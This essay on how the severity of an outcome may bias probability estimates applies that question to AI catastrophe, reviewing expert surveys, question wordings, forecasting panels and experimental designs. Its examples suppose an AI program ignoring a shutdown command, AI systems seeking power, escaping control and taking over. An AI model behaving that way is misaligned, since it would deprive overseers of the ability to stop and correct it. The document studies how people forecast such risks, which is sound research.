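Being able to act against a disaster may affect how much people prepare for it more than how probable they think it is. In 2012, the town of Kuroshio learned that it could face the largest tsunami expected anywhere in Japan. Nakano, Takahara and Miyamae describe a "Noah's Ark effect" there, in which an extreme scenario leads people to prepare more rather than give up, in contrast to the dulling effect of false alarms. They studied newspaper articles about disaster prevention, which can't show how probable the residents thought the tsunami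 was.

Fear of ridicule could lead people to state a lower probability than they believe, much as precaution can lead them to state a higher one. An engineer who believes a dam has a 5% chance of failing may tell her colleagues 1% because the last person who said 5% was ridiculed. As with precaution, asking her in private could reveal her real estimate.

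## Judging whether severity has raised estimates of AI catastrophe

People disagree about the danger from artificial intelligence (AI) more than about almost any other hazard. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two computer scientists: Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who believes it is effectively zero. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent, such as humanity losing control of its future. The outcome could hardly be worse, nobody knows its probability with any precision, and people usually ask for an estimate because they are deciding what to do. If people raise estimates as a precaution, we would therefore expect them to do so here more than anywhere, but this is a prediction, not evidence that they do.

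To measure the effect, researchers would have to repeat something like the orchard experiment with an AI event. All participants might read the same test results for a program and estimate the chance that it will ignore a shutdown command in the coming year. Half would read that the program manages a library catalogue, and half that it runs a national power grid. Both versions would also have to describe the same safeguards, because engineers would normally guard the grid more carefully.

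Published experiments of this kind are hard to find, so surveys and forecasts of AI catastrophe are only indirect evidence about the effect of severity. None of them can show how many percentage points, if any, severity has added to the estimates.

### Why "catastrophe" and "extinction" can't be compared

A tempting substitute is to ask the same people how likely an AI catastrophe is and how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and to see whether the worse event gets the higher number. But suppose "catastrophe" means that AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within a few years. If AI kills everyone in that time, it has also killed more than 10%, so extinction of this kind can't be more probable than a catastrophe:

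P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction if there is a catastrophe)

Suppose the evidence supports a 6% chance of a catastrophe and a one-in-three chance that it would end in extinction, so the probability of extinction is 2%. A forecaster whose fear adds three percentage points to her estimate of extinction alone will answer 6% for catastrophe and 5% for extinction. Her answers are consistent, because extinction has the lower probability, but severity has more than doubled her estimate of it. Another forecaster might answer 6% and 8%. Her answers contradict each other, but severity may not be the reason, because she may find extinction easier to picture than the death of one person in ten.

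Existential catastrophes are harder to place, because some of them need not involve mass death. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) keeps the probability of a catastrophe apart from the probability that it leads to an existential endpoint, and points out that people could also lose meaningful control permanently through gradual changes in institutions, without any such catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster sees a 4% chance of a catastrophe, a 25% chance that it would be existential, and a 5% chance of gradual, permanent loss of control if there is no catastrophe. Her total for existential outcomes is

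0.04 × 0.25 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 5.8%

A forecaster can consistently give an existential outcome a higher probability than a catastrophe if her definition of the existential outcome includes events that her definition of catastrophe leaves out. A reader therefore has to find out what each term included before concluding that the estimates contradict each other or show a severity effect.

Some studies avoid the overlap by asking about separate levels of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks, with probabilities for severity levels from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) over the next five years. This makes clear which degree of harm each probability refers to. It still can't show a severity effect, because the levels are different events with different base rates.

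### Three wordings of the extinction question

The best-known estimates come from surveys of AI researchers by the AI Impacts project. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in the autumn of 2023. Some received a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in one of three wordings that differed in the cause or the period they specified.

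| What would cause the outcome | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The outcome is equally severe in every row, so the differences between rows show how much answers can change for reasons other than severity. If AI systems that nobody can control wipe out humanity, then AI advances have wiped out humanity, so the question about control should have received the lower answers, but it received the higher ones. The gap between the means was 3.2 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 5.5, calculated from the published standard deviations. In the 2022 survey the gap was 4.8 points in the same direction, but only 311 people answered the two questions and the interval includes zero.

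Mentioning control may have helped people imagine how the disaster would come about. The wording is also ambiguous, and a hurried researcher could read it as asking how likely extinction is if humans turn out to be unable to control AI, which is a different and presumably higher probability. Either way, a change of wording that did not alter the harm moved the average by about as much as the poisoned apples did in the orchard experiments. It therefore makes sense to compare the questions in two AI surveys before attributing a three-point gap between them to fear.

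The same survey also asked people to assume that machines will reach human-level intelligence, and to divide 100% among several long-run impacts, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Since this question covers a broader class of outcomes and takes the technology for granted, the answers should be at least as high as those in the table. The median was 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Having to split 100% probably held the answers down, so the low mean is not evidence that people were less alarmed when extinction was only an example.

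#### What else the researchers' answers suggest

Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that asking researchers about extinction in this way promotes the idea of the threat. They may well be right, since a question can make an outcome seem worth considering. Measuring the size of this effect would require asking comparable researchers about the same event without mentioning extinction, which none of the AI Impacts wordings does.

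Grace and colleagues also had researchers rate how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. Only one trait, taking actions to gain power, had a median rating below "even chance", and Grace and colleagues call it arguably the most sinister of the eleven. This rules out only a crude rule that the worst prospect always gets the highest estimate, because the traits are different events and could differ in likelihood for reasons other than severity.

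The answers also don't look like the product of one overall feeling about AI, which counts against the affect heuristic as their main source. Someone who judged only by whether AI felt good or bad would expect either great benefits or great harm, but 64% of participants gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely overall, nearly half still put the chance of extremely bad ones at 5% or more. However, a researcher could hold a balanced view and still overestimate the chance of extinction by a few percentage points.

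The survey's ratings of concern are less informative. Researchers rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues say they can't tell whether respondents rated a scenario highly because they thought it likely, disastrous or both.

#### The newer survey

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Czech technology site Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, 1,489 people answered a question about extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, with a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that, in what appears to be the same survey, a quarter of researchers said 1%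 or less and a quarter said 25% or more.

The median appears to have doubled since 2023, but neither account makes clear which wording produced the new figure. If it was the wording about control, the median was already 10% in 2023. If it was the wording about AI advances in general, the mean rose by less than two points, and a median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few people change their minds. Extinction didn't become worse between the two surveys, but AI systems became considerably more capable, so any rise would more plausibly reflect new evidence than a stronger severity effect.

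### Who gives the estimate

The same outcome gets very different estimates from different groups.

| Group | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 1,489 | 10% | 18% |
| Leaders and thinkers on existential risk and AI safety, February 2026 | 59 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, before it began | Not given here | In the range 40–60% | 50.5% |

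The questions differ a little, and the third row's question, about extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, doesn't specify AI as the cause. The outcomes are still about equally severe. Severity could have raised all the estimates, but it can't explain why the Harvard audience's estimate was three times the researchers' average unless it affected that audience much more.

Selection is a simpler explanation, since people who already believe that AI might end humanity are more likely to attend an event about it or make it their career. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the source of the Harvard figures, lists self-selection as a likely cause, along with progress in AI since 2023 and the addition of the word "unimpeded" to the question. That word could matter a good deal, because someone who expects governments to step in before a disaster can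 think a disaster is unlikely but would be likely if nobody intervened.

Selection could also affect the AI Impacts surveys, since only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, and about a tenth in 2024. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. If half of respondents gave such high estimates, but researchers who held them were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up only a third of everyone contacted. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes precautions against this, including paying participants and obscuring the topic in invitations. Researchers who don't know that a survey covers extinction can't decline for that reason. The organisers also found that most groups they could compare had replied at similar rates. This makes a strong bias less likely, but it can't rule out bias in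 opinions that nobody had recorded beforehand.

Interviews with insiders are even more selective. Smartmania describes a series in which Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked for the first two companies, puts the chance of extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. He presumably means that nobody should accept such a risk. If so, he has rightly used severity to judge whether the risk is acceptable, not to estimate its probability. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented, so the interviews can't show what AI employees in general believe.

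Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. This correlation is consistent with three explanations that are difficult to separate. The researchers may have learned something that persuaded them, or they may have thought about the subject because they were already worried. Dwelling on extinction may also have made it seem more likely, which would be a severity effect or something close to it.

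Each side can also accuse the other of not understanding the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. In the 2023 survey, about 55% of the researchers asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. If the disagreement comes mainly from differences in understanding, correcting for the severity effect would not settle it.

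Severity may also have raised language models' estimates of AI catastrophe, even though the models have no personal stake in the outcome. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a 2026 study, put the AI Impacts question to 241 models. Their median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than that of the surveyed researchers. But the models learned from human writing, which includes arguments about extinction and earlier survey results. Their answers are therefore not 241 independent opinions, and any severity effect in that writing could have carried over.

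### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute compares specialists with superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate at predicting other things. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Superforecasters have stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, so it is uncertain how much of their skill applies to that question.

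In 2022 the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts from June to October, in four stages that included discussion. The specialists and the generalists disagreed strongly about the main dangers, and discussion did not resolve their disagreements.

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 in the "concerned" group were all specialists and gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. The 11 sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The participants then worked together to find near-term events whose outcomes would most change their minds. This is a sensible way to separate the explanations, because a forecaster who relies on a particular view of how AI will develop should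 be able to name developments that would contradict it, while someone whose estimate comes mostly from dread would find that harder.

The two groups differed by a factor of about 167. The gap was much smaller, a factor of 32, when the institute asked for the probability that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median concerned participant gave 32% and the median sceptic 1%. The definitions may have contributed to the difference. The study's definition of an existential catastrophe required the population or the economy to collapse, and one reader objected that in the AI takeovers he considered most typical, the economy would expand enormously and whoever was in power would keep some people alive. Someone who expects that kind of takeover could give a low answer to the study's question and still think humanity likely to lose control.

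#### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, and sometimes members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports its survey from 19 May to 10 June 2026, which included a question about a much smaller harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

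So superforecasters, who made up most of the sceptical group in 2023, were slightly more pessimistic than experts about this kind of event, and evidently don't dismiss AI as harmless. Their disagreement with specialists seems to concern the largest disasters, although the 2023 study and the 2026 panel involved different people, and AI progressed for three years between them. A severity effect would produce this pattern if it raised specialists' estimates mainly for the worst outcomes, as would an absurdity reaction that lowered superforecasters' estimates for those outcomes. An honest disagreement about whether a serious accident can grow into the end of humanity would also produce it.

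The panel's forecasts support the last of these to some extent. Experts judged how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, and the median answer was very different for slow and rapid progress in AI up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

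| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The catastrophe is the same in both columns, so its severity can't account for the difference between them. Two people who agree completely about the danger in each scenario can therefore disagree about the total, just because they expect AI to develop at different speeds. If r is the probability of rapid progress and we treat everything else as slow, the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is

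r × 10% + (1 − r) × 2%

A person who is 90% sure of rapid progress gets 9.2%, and one who gives it a 10% chance gets 2.8%. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, puts the average expert's probability of rapid progress at 23%, which would give 3.8%. However, a reader has argued that the announcement misreported the experts' answers.

The formula also shows that different views about the speed of progress can explain only a small part of the 2023 gap between 0.12% and 20%. The result stays between 2% and 10%, a factor of five, whatever the value of r. People must also disagree about what happens once AI is powerful, including whether anyone could control it and how governments would respond.

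In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the threshold of 10% of humanity, and some expected warning events to lead to protective rules first. This is one of the few cases in which severity can legitimately lower a probability, because people may work harder to prevent a worse disaster. Complacency or fear need not explain why one specialist says 2% and another says 10%, since they may disagree about whether such efforts will succeed.

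The panel also disagreed about what counts as a catastrophe caused by AI. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%. Forecasters who attributed a large share of the total risk to AI argued that it is becoming part of almost every route to disaster. Others thought dangers that don't involve AI were substantial. If a nuclear war began after an AI system misread a radar signal, the first group would probably attribute it to AI, while the second might attribute it to nuclear weapons. Their estimates for "AI catastrophe" would then differ even if they agreed on the chance of the war.

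### Frightening messages about AI

A study that tells people about an AI disaster and then asks how probable it is could come closer to testing the effect of severity, but only if the message doesn't also give them reasons to expect the disaster. The Harvard study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured a stated probability, in broad ranges, rather than concern or perceived risk. But people who attend an event about existential risk hear arguments as well as descriptions of what might happen. Their estimates may rise because they learned something, or fall because the speakers answered a worry they already had.

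The audience's high starting estimates are another problem. Half of a group that already averages 50.5% before anyone has spoken will mostly have made up their minds, and what changes their estimates may not change other people's. The result would be hard to apply to the typical AI researcher, who starts at 5% or 10%.

A better experiment would give everyone the same arguments about how an AI system might escape control. Half the participants would then read a page about life after an escape, while the others would read an equally long page about something harmless. Everyone would then estimate the chance of the escape, not of the disaster that follows. If the first group gave higher estimates, the description of the harm must have raised them, since it contained nothing about how likely an escape is.

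Public events offer a weak natural version of such a study. In May 2023, between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, many of the field's best-known scientists signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and extinction received much more attention as a result. Yet the mean answer to the question about AI advances rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the mean for the question about control fell slightly. If talk of extinction raised researchers' estimates substantially, we might have expected a larger increase. But only 149 people answered the first question in 2022, so the data are compatible with a rise of up to four points, which is as large as the severity effect in most of the experiments.

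### How much severity could explain

Suppose severity adds about three points to an estimate of the probability of extinction from AI, as it did on average to estimates in the orchard study. Without it, the researchers' median of 5% would have been about 2%, so severity would account for more than half of the stated figure. The concerned specialists' estimate of 20% would fall only to 17%. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is too low to include a three-point addition. If the effect is proportional instead, removing it would hardly change any of these figures.

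Nobody knows whether the end of humanity raises probability estimates more than the poisoning of a child does. But an effect of three points can't explain why one group estimates 20% and another 0.12%, or why a quarter of researchers say at least 25% and another quarter say at most 1%. To produce differences this large, severity would have to affect some people's estimates many times more strongly than any experiment has found.

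There is even less direct evidence for an effect of strangeness. It could explain why the sceptics give much lower probabilities of extinction than the specialists do, while superforecasters give higher probabilities than the specialists for accidents that kill 50 people. But a forecaster who reasoned only from base rates would show the same pattern, because large accidents with new technology have happened many times and human extinction has not. To detect an absurdity reaction, someone would have to describe the same AI event in familiar and in strange terms and compare the estimates.

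Different views of AI are the best supported of the three explanations, because the panel's forecasts for a single catastrophe changed fivefold depending on the scenario for AI progress. But the median of 10% under rapid progress is still an estimate of something terrible, so fear may have raised it. Fear could also influence which scenario a person finds convincing. Someone who can't stop thinking about extinction may come to expect rapid progress, and her forecast would then seem to rest entirely on technical reasoning.

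A single estimate is therefore best compared with those of people who share the forecaster's assumptions. Suppose an adviser puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and is almost certain that progress will be rapid. The average of a general survey is a poor comparison because many respondents expect slower progress. The panel's median for rapid progress, 10%, is a better one if she means the same kind of catastrophe. Her views on progress then account for the difference between 2% and 10%, but she still has to justify the difference between 10% and 20%. She may have good reasons, such as evidence that AI systems are harder to control than the panel assumed. If she can add only that the outcome would be the end of everything, that justifies spending more on preventing it but does not justify doubling the probability.

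## Wording questions so that severity stays out of the estimate

The question "How likely is it that AI will destroy us?" builds severity into its wording. Respondents also have to guess what counts as destroying us, by when, and whether the person asking wants a forecast or a warning. A better question asks how likely it is that, at least once in the next twelve months, a particular program will keep running for more than 60 seconds after its operator sends a stop command. This wording doesn't prompt respondents to think about the consequences, though they may still do so.

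### A procedure in five steps

1. Define the event by conditions that an observer could check.
2. Leave its consequences out of the description.
3. Tell the respondent what the probability is for.
4. Ask for the probability before asking anything about harm.
5. Ask for the harm in a separate question.

Tests of the whole procedure are hard to find, and the steps have unequal support.

The case for defining outcomes by observable conditions is indirect. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a change of wording that didn't alter the harm described moved the average by about three points. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists the use of answer ranges, rather than exact numbers, among the possible reasons for its high estimates. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out that feedback on accuracy is slow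 in this field and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. If a question asks about an observable event, someone can at least check the forecast later. But a precise definition doesn't make the outcome less severe, and no experiment here shows that it shrinks the severity effect.

Leaving out the consequences has the most direct support, because estimates rose when the orchard and dice experiments made the consequences more severe. The bomber studies are the main reason for doubt. Leaving out the consequences can also remove evidence about the safeguards, so a question that hides what the program runs should describe its safeguards. Words such as "rogue" and "escape" reintroduce the consequences.

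Telling people what their estimate is for, such as "a minister will use your answer", could raise it, since Harris's participants gave higher estimates when the farmer had asked for help with a decision. The instruction should instead explain who will allow for the harm, for example: "Please do not adjust your answer for how serious the event would be. We will ask about that next and multiply the two." This removes the reason for rounding up as a precaution, but it can't correct the estimates of people who already believe the event is more likely because it is severe. Liefgreen and colleagues also want clarity about how forecasters intend their likelihood categories to be used, but only reasoning supports this particular instruction.

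The same goes for asking about probability first. Johnson and Tversky found that sad stories raised estimates of unrelated causes of death, so upsetting material can carry over to later answers, but they did not swap the order of a probability question and a harm question. The order is also hard to keep in a long survey. According to AI Impacts, two types of question in its 2023 survey mentioned human extinction, and 97% of respondents answered one type and 95% the other. Anyone who has just answered one of these questions still has extinction in mind at the next. An organiser could put such questions last, or randomise the order and compare the answers.

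The evidence on asking a separate question about harm is discouraging. Some of the weather professionals who had a severity column still chose a higher likelihood row for a more severe outcome, and Liefgreen and colleagues found that experience with risk matrices made no difference to the effect. However, those participants had already read about the impact and gave both answers with one click, so asking about harm on a later page might work better. Even if it doesn't, it records severity separately, so an analyst can see whether someone has counted it twice.

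### Splitting a catastrophe into a chain

Suppose an official wants to estimate the chance that an AI program running a city's water treatment will kill more than 1,000 people in the next ten years. She can ask an expert four questions instead of asking for the probability outright. Each question assumes that the events in the earlier ones have happened.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will the city let an AI program control the chemical dosing? | 50% |
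| If so, will the program ignore a stop command at least once? | 10% |
| If it does, will staff fail to cut its power within an hour? | 20% |
| If they fail, will more than 1,000 people die as a result? | 10% |

The probability of this sequence is the product of the answers:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Only the last question mentions deaths. If the thought of them adds three percentage points to that answer, the combined estimate rises from 0.1% to 0.13%. Adding the same three points to a direct estimate of 0.1% would give 3.1%, 31 times as high. Even if severity adds three points to all four answers, the combined estimate only about doubles, to 0.21%.

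This advantage depends on severity adding a fixed number of points. If severity instead raises each answer by 6% of its value, a direct estimate rises by 6%, while a chain of four affected answers rises by 1.06⁴ − 1 = 26%. The chain then inflates the estimate more than asking directly, unless the earlier questions keep the expert from thinking about the deaths.

The method also fails if the expert forgets what each question assumes. For example, staff may fail to cut the power in 20% of ordinary emergencies but in 50% of those where the program has just ignored a stop command, because whatever broke the stop command may have broken the alarm too. An expert who forgets the ignored command and answers 20% instead of 50% will produce a final estimate that is only 40% of what it should be. Each question should therefore repeat the earlier events in full.

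From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with "conditional trees", sets of linked questions about risks from advanced AI. It interviewed 24 people and aimed to generate questions that would help decision-makers. This work supports using conditional questions to find out what a forecast depends on, but it isn't evidence that multiplying the answers gives a more accurate total.

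#### How a list can raise the total

The official's chain describes one route to disaster. If she wants the chance of a disaster by any route, she has to add the others, and listing them, which psychologists call unpacking, can change her estimate. According to support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, people judge a description of an event rather than the event itself, and they usually give a higher probability to a description that spells out the parts. Steven Sloman and colleagues later found in experiments that unpacking an event into untypical examples can lower its judged probability.

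Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. She is then asked separately about five routes to it: an engineered disease, a war, a failure of the power supply, a failure of the food supply and "any other route". She gives each one 1%. If no two of these can happen together, her total is now 5%. She may have remembered a route she had overlooked, in which case 5% is the better estimate. Or 1% may be the smallest number she is willing to write, and a list of twenty routes would have brought her to 20%. It helps to ask for the total first, then for the parts, and then let her reconcile the two. Keeping all three answers shows how much the list changed her estimate.

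#### How a long chain can lower it

Long chains of events produce estimates that are too low when people are reluctant to give answers near 100%. If a disaster needs ten events and a forecaster gives each 90%, the product is 0.9¹⁰ = 35%. If the right figure for each was 97%, the product should have been 0.97¹⁰ = 74%. Anyone who wants a low total can also get one by dividing the story into more steps and giving each a plausible probability.

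A very small product deserves particular suspicion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that an expert's calculation gives the probability of an outcome only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory, the model or the arithmetic may be wrong. If A means that the argument is sound, then

P(disaster) = P(disaster if A) × P(A) + P(disaster if not A) × P(not A)

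Suppose a chain gives a probability of one in a million. The analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that the chain has left out something important, and in that case would put the probability of disaster at one in a thousand. That possibility adds 0.01 × 0.001, or ten in a million, which is nearly all of the total of about eleven in a million. Ord and colleagues used the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case, but their point applies to any estimate smaller than the chance that its author made a mistake. However, the analyst must now also estimate the probability of disaster if the argument fails, and that estimate is as susceptible to a severity effect as the original one.

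### Letting different people judge likelihood and harm

If a question is split into a chain of steps, some of the people estimating those steps don't have to be told the stakes. A software tester can estimate how often a program ignores a stop command without knowing that the program will run a water plant, and a doctor can estimate deaths from a chemical without judging the software. Nichols and Zeckhauser's division between risk assessment and risk management follows the same logic.

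The two groups can't work in complete isolation, however. Take a harbour gate that may jam. In half of all years the storms are heavy, the gate has a 10% chance of jamming, and a jam costs $10 million. In the other years the chance is 2% and the cost $1 million. The likelihood group correctly reports an average chance of 6%. If the harm group averages the two costs, it reports $5.5 million, and the product is $330,000 a year. The real expected loss is

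0.5 × 0.10 × $10 million + 0.5 × 0.02 × $1 million = $510,000

The harm group got the cost wrong because it didn't know that five out of six jams happen in heavy storms. Once it knows, it will put the average cost of a jam at $8.5 million, and 6% of that is $510,000. So the likelihood group should tell the harm group when the event tends to happen. The harm group needs to tell the likelihood group only about any precautions that people will take because the cost is so high.

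With AI catastrophe, most people who know enough to judge the likelihood already know the stakes. A researcher who reads "ignores a stop command" has probably also read about extinction. An organiser could recruit people who haven't, but their estimates may be less accurate. In the orchard studies, people's ordinary errors at the lowest probability were larger than the effect of the poison. If ignorance of the field reduces accuracy more than severity does, experts are the better judges even if severity affects their estimates. A compromise is to give experts the technical part of the chain with the name and purpose of the program removed, and to have a few outsiders judge the same material. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI, and the last link, from failure to mass death, can't be disguised.

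### Answer formats for very small probabilities

The format of the answer can matter far more than the severity of the event. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates as part of its 2022 tournament. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten events with their probabilities, such as tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The figures come from the tournament report, which the institute introduced in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the institute's research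 director repeats them in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

The estimate for AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. Someone who gave both answers can't have meant both literally, because in a world of eight billion people, 2% means 160 million expected deaths and 1 in 30 million means fewer than 300.

The institute changed both the format and the reference events, so the result can't show which of them mattered, although people often describe it as a comparison of percentages with odds. In a further survey Karger reports, which left out the rarest reference events, several people chose the lowest number they could see. He thinks they may be very badly calibrated, or may just be saying that the risk is very low. On the second reading, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million measures much, since people used each to express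 "very unlikely" on the scale provided. Karger also mentions Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

AI's share of the total estimated extinction risk was similar in both formats, at 40% in percentages and 50% in the 1-in-X format. Members of the public may therefore have a fairly stable view of AI's share of the danger but no stable view of how large the total danger is.

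The lower answers aren't necessarily accurate or free of the severity effect. To learn whether dread contributed to the 2%, the institute would have needed to ask about a harmless event in both formats, because someone who gives 2% for extinction may also give 2% for an equally rare event that hurts nobody. At the time of the interview, the institute hadn't tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. In the discussion below the announcement, one commenter expects superforecasters to be less affected because they are more fluent with probabilities. Another replies that, with a discrepancy of six orders of magnitude, they could be less affected and still be far off.

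Researchers may be able to find out which format works best by testing formats on rare events whose frequency they know. Karger tried this on his interviewer, who first put an American's lifetime chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. Karger's figure for stings was about 1 in 50,000. He says he doesn't know whether reference events help on average. In a larger experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, early data from a few hundred people suggested that some formats give more accurate answers than others.

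Until those results are in, advice has to come from research on readers rather than forecasters. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that expected frequencies, such as "3 out of 10,000", may be more useful than percentages for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals. It warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, because people may think 1 in 700 is a larger chance than 1 in 500. It also recommends giving the same figure in more than one format. A questionnaire could therefore let people answer in either form and show them the equivalent: "You answered 2%, which is 20,000 in a million. Is that what you meant?" Any reference events it offers should cover the whole range and should not involve death. Rolling two sixes in a row (1 in 36) and rolling six sixes in a row (1 in 46,656) give a sense of scale without adding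 another source of dread. This last suggestion is based only on reasoning.

### An experiment on an AI failure

In a test of severity with an AI event, every participant could read that a company has installed identical copies of a program to run water pumps at 400 sites. The stop switch and staff training are the same at every site, and the company drew lots to decide which copy went where. Participants then look for ten seconds at a grid of 3,000 squares, one for each test of the stop command. Sixty dark squares, scattered at random, mark the tests in which the program kept pumping for more than 60 seconds. Participants estimate how likely the program at Site 212 is to keep pumping for that long the next time its operator sends the command. The correct answer is 60/3,000, or 2%.

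A computer randomly assigns each person one of two consequences to read about. Half read that the pump at Site 212 feeds an ornamental fountain, and that a failure would soak a lawn. The other half read that it adds a chemical to a city's drinking water, and that a failure would poison thousands of people. The two descriptions are equally long, and nobody sees both. Because the company drew lots, the danger at the site isn't evidence about the program. After giving the probability, participants rate the harm, say whether they thought anyone could still prevent it, and answer a question that checks whether they understood that all sites have the same equipment. The researchers set their rules for excluding people in advance and apply them without knowing which description each person read.

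A simple comparison of two groups needs about 95 people per group for 80% power, a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect, if partial eta squared is .04, as in the second orchard study. It needs about 190 per group if partial eta squared is .02, as in the third. Both sample sizes are probably too small for this design. The orchard studies averaged each person's answers over three grids, and an average varies less than a single answer. If a person's three answers correlate at .5, a test with one answer needs 50% more people. The published effects may also be overestimates, and an effect of .01 would need about 390 people per group.

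Randomly assigning question wordings is feasible even with specialists. AI Impacts already does this, and in 2023 more than 600 researchers answered each version of its extinction question.

People judge how likely an AI catastrophe is by weighing arguments and uneven test reports, and a grid of dots imitates this poorly. A second version could replace the grid with a four-page file on the program's behaviour. The question would then have no correct answer, but a difference between the groups would still be a severity effect, because both would have read the same file.

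#### Why the analysis should use log-odds

Comparing the groups' average percentages works badly near zero. If the poisoned water doubles everybody's estimate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the expected loss also doubles, but the averages differ by only 0.1 percentage points. One person in a hundred answering 50% would move a group's average by five times as much. Such high answers are common. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) mentions US estimates of extinction from AI in which the most common answer was about 1% and the median about 15%.

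Log-odds put the answers on a scale where ratios count:

log-odds = ln[p / (1 − p)]

| Change in the estimate | Difference in points | Difference in log-odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 53% | 3 | 0.12 | 1.13 |
| 2% to 5% | 3 | 0.95 | 2.6 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.69 | 2.0 |

The choice of scale can change the conclusion. During the institute's tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap between the two medians shrank by more than half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but by less than a fifth in log-odds. Karger says that the right measure depends on what the forecasts are for. Ratios matter more for expected damage, and percentage points matter more for bringing a risk below a fixed level such as 5%.

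Running the AI experiment with several grids, such as ones with 0.2%, 2% and 50% dark squares, would also show what form the severity effect takes. If severity multiplies the odds by a constant, the difference in log-odds will be the same for every grid. If it adds a constant number of percentage points, the difference in log-odds will be largest for the 0.2% grid.

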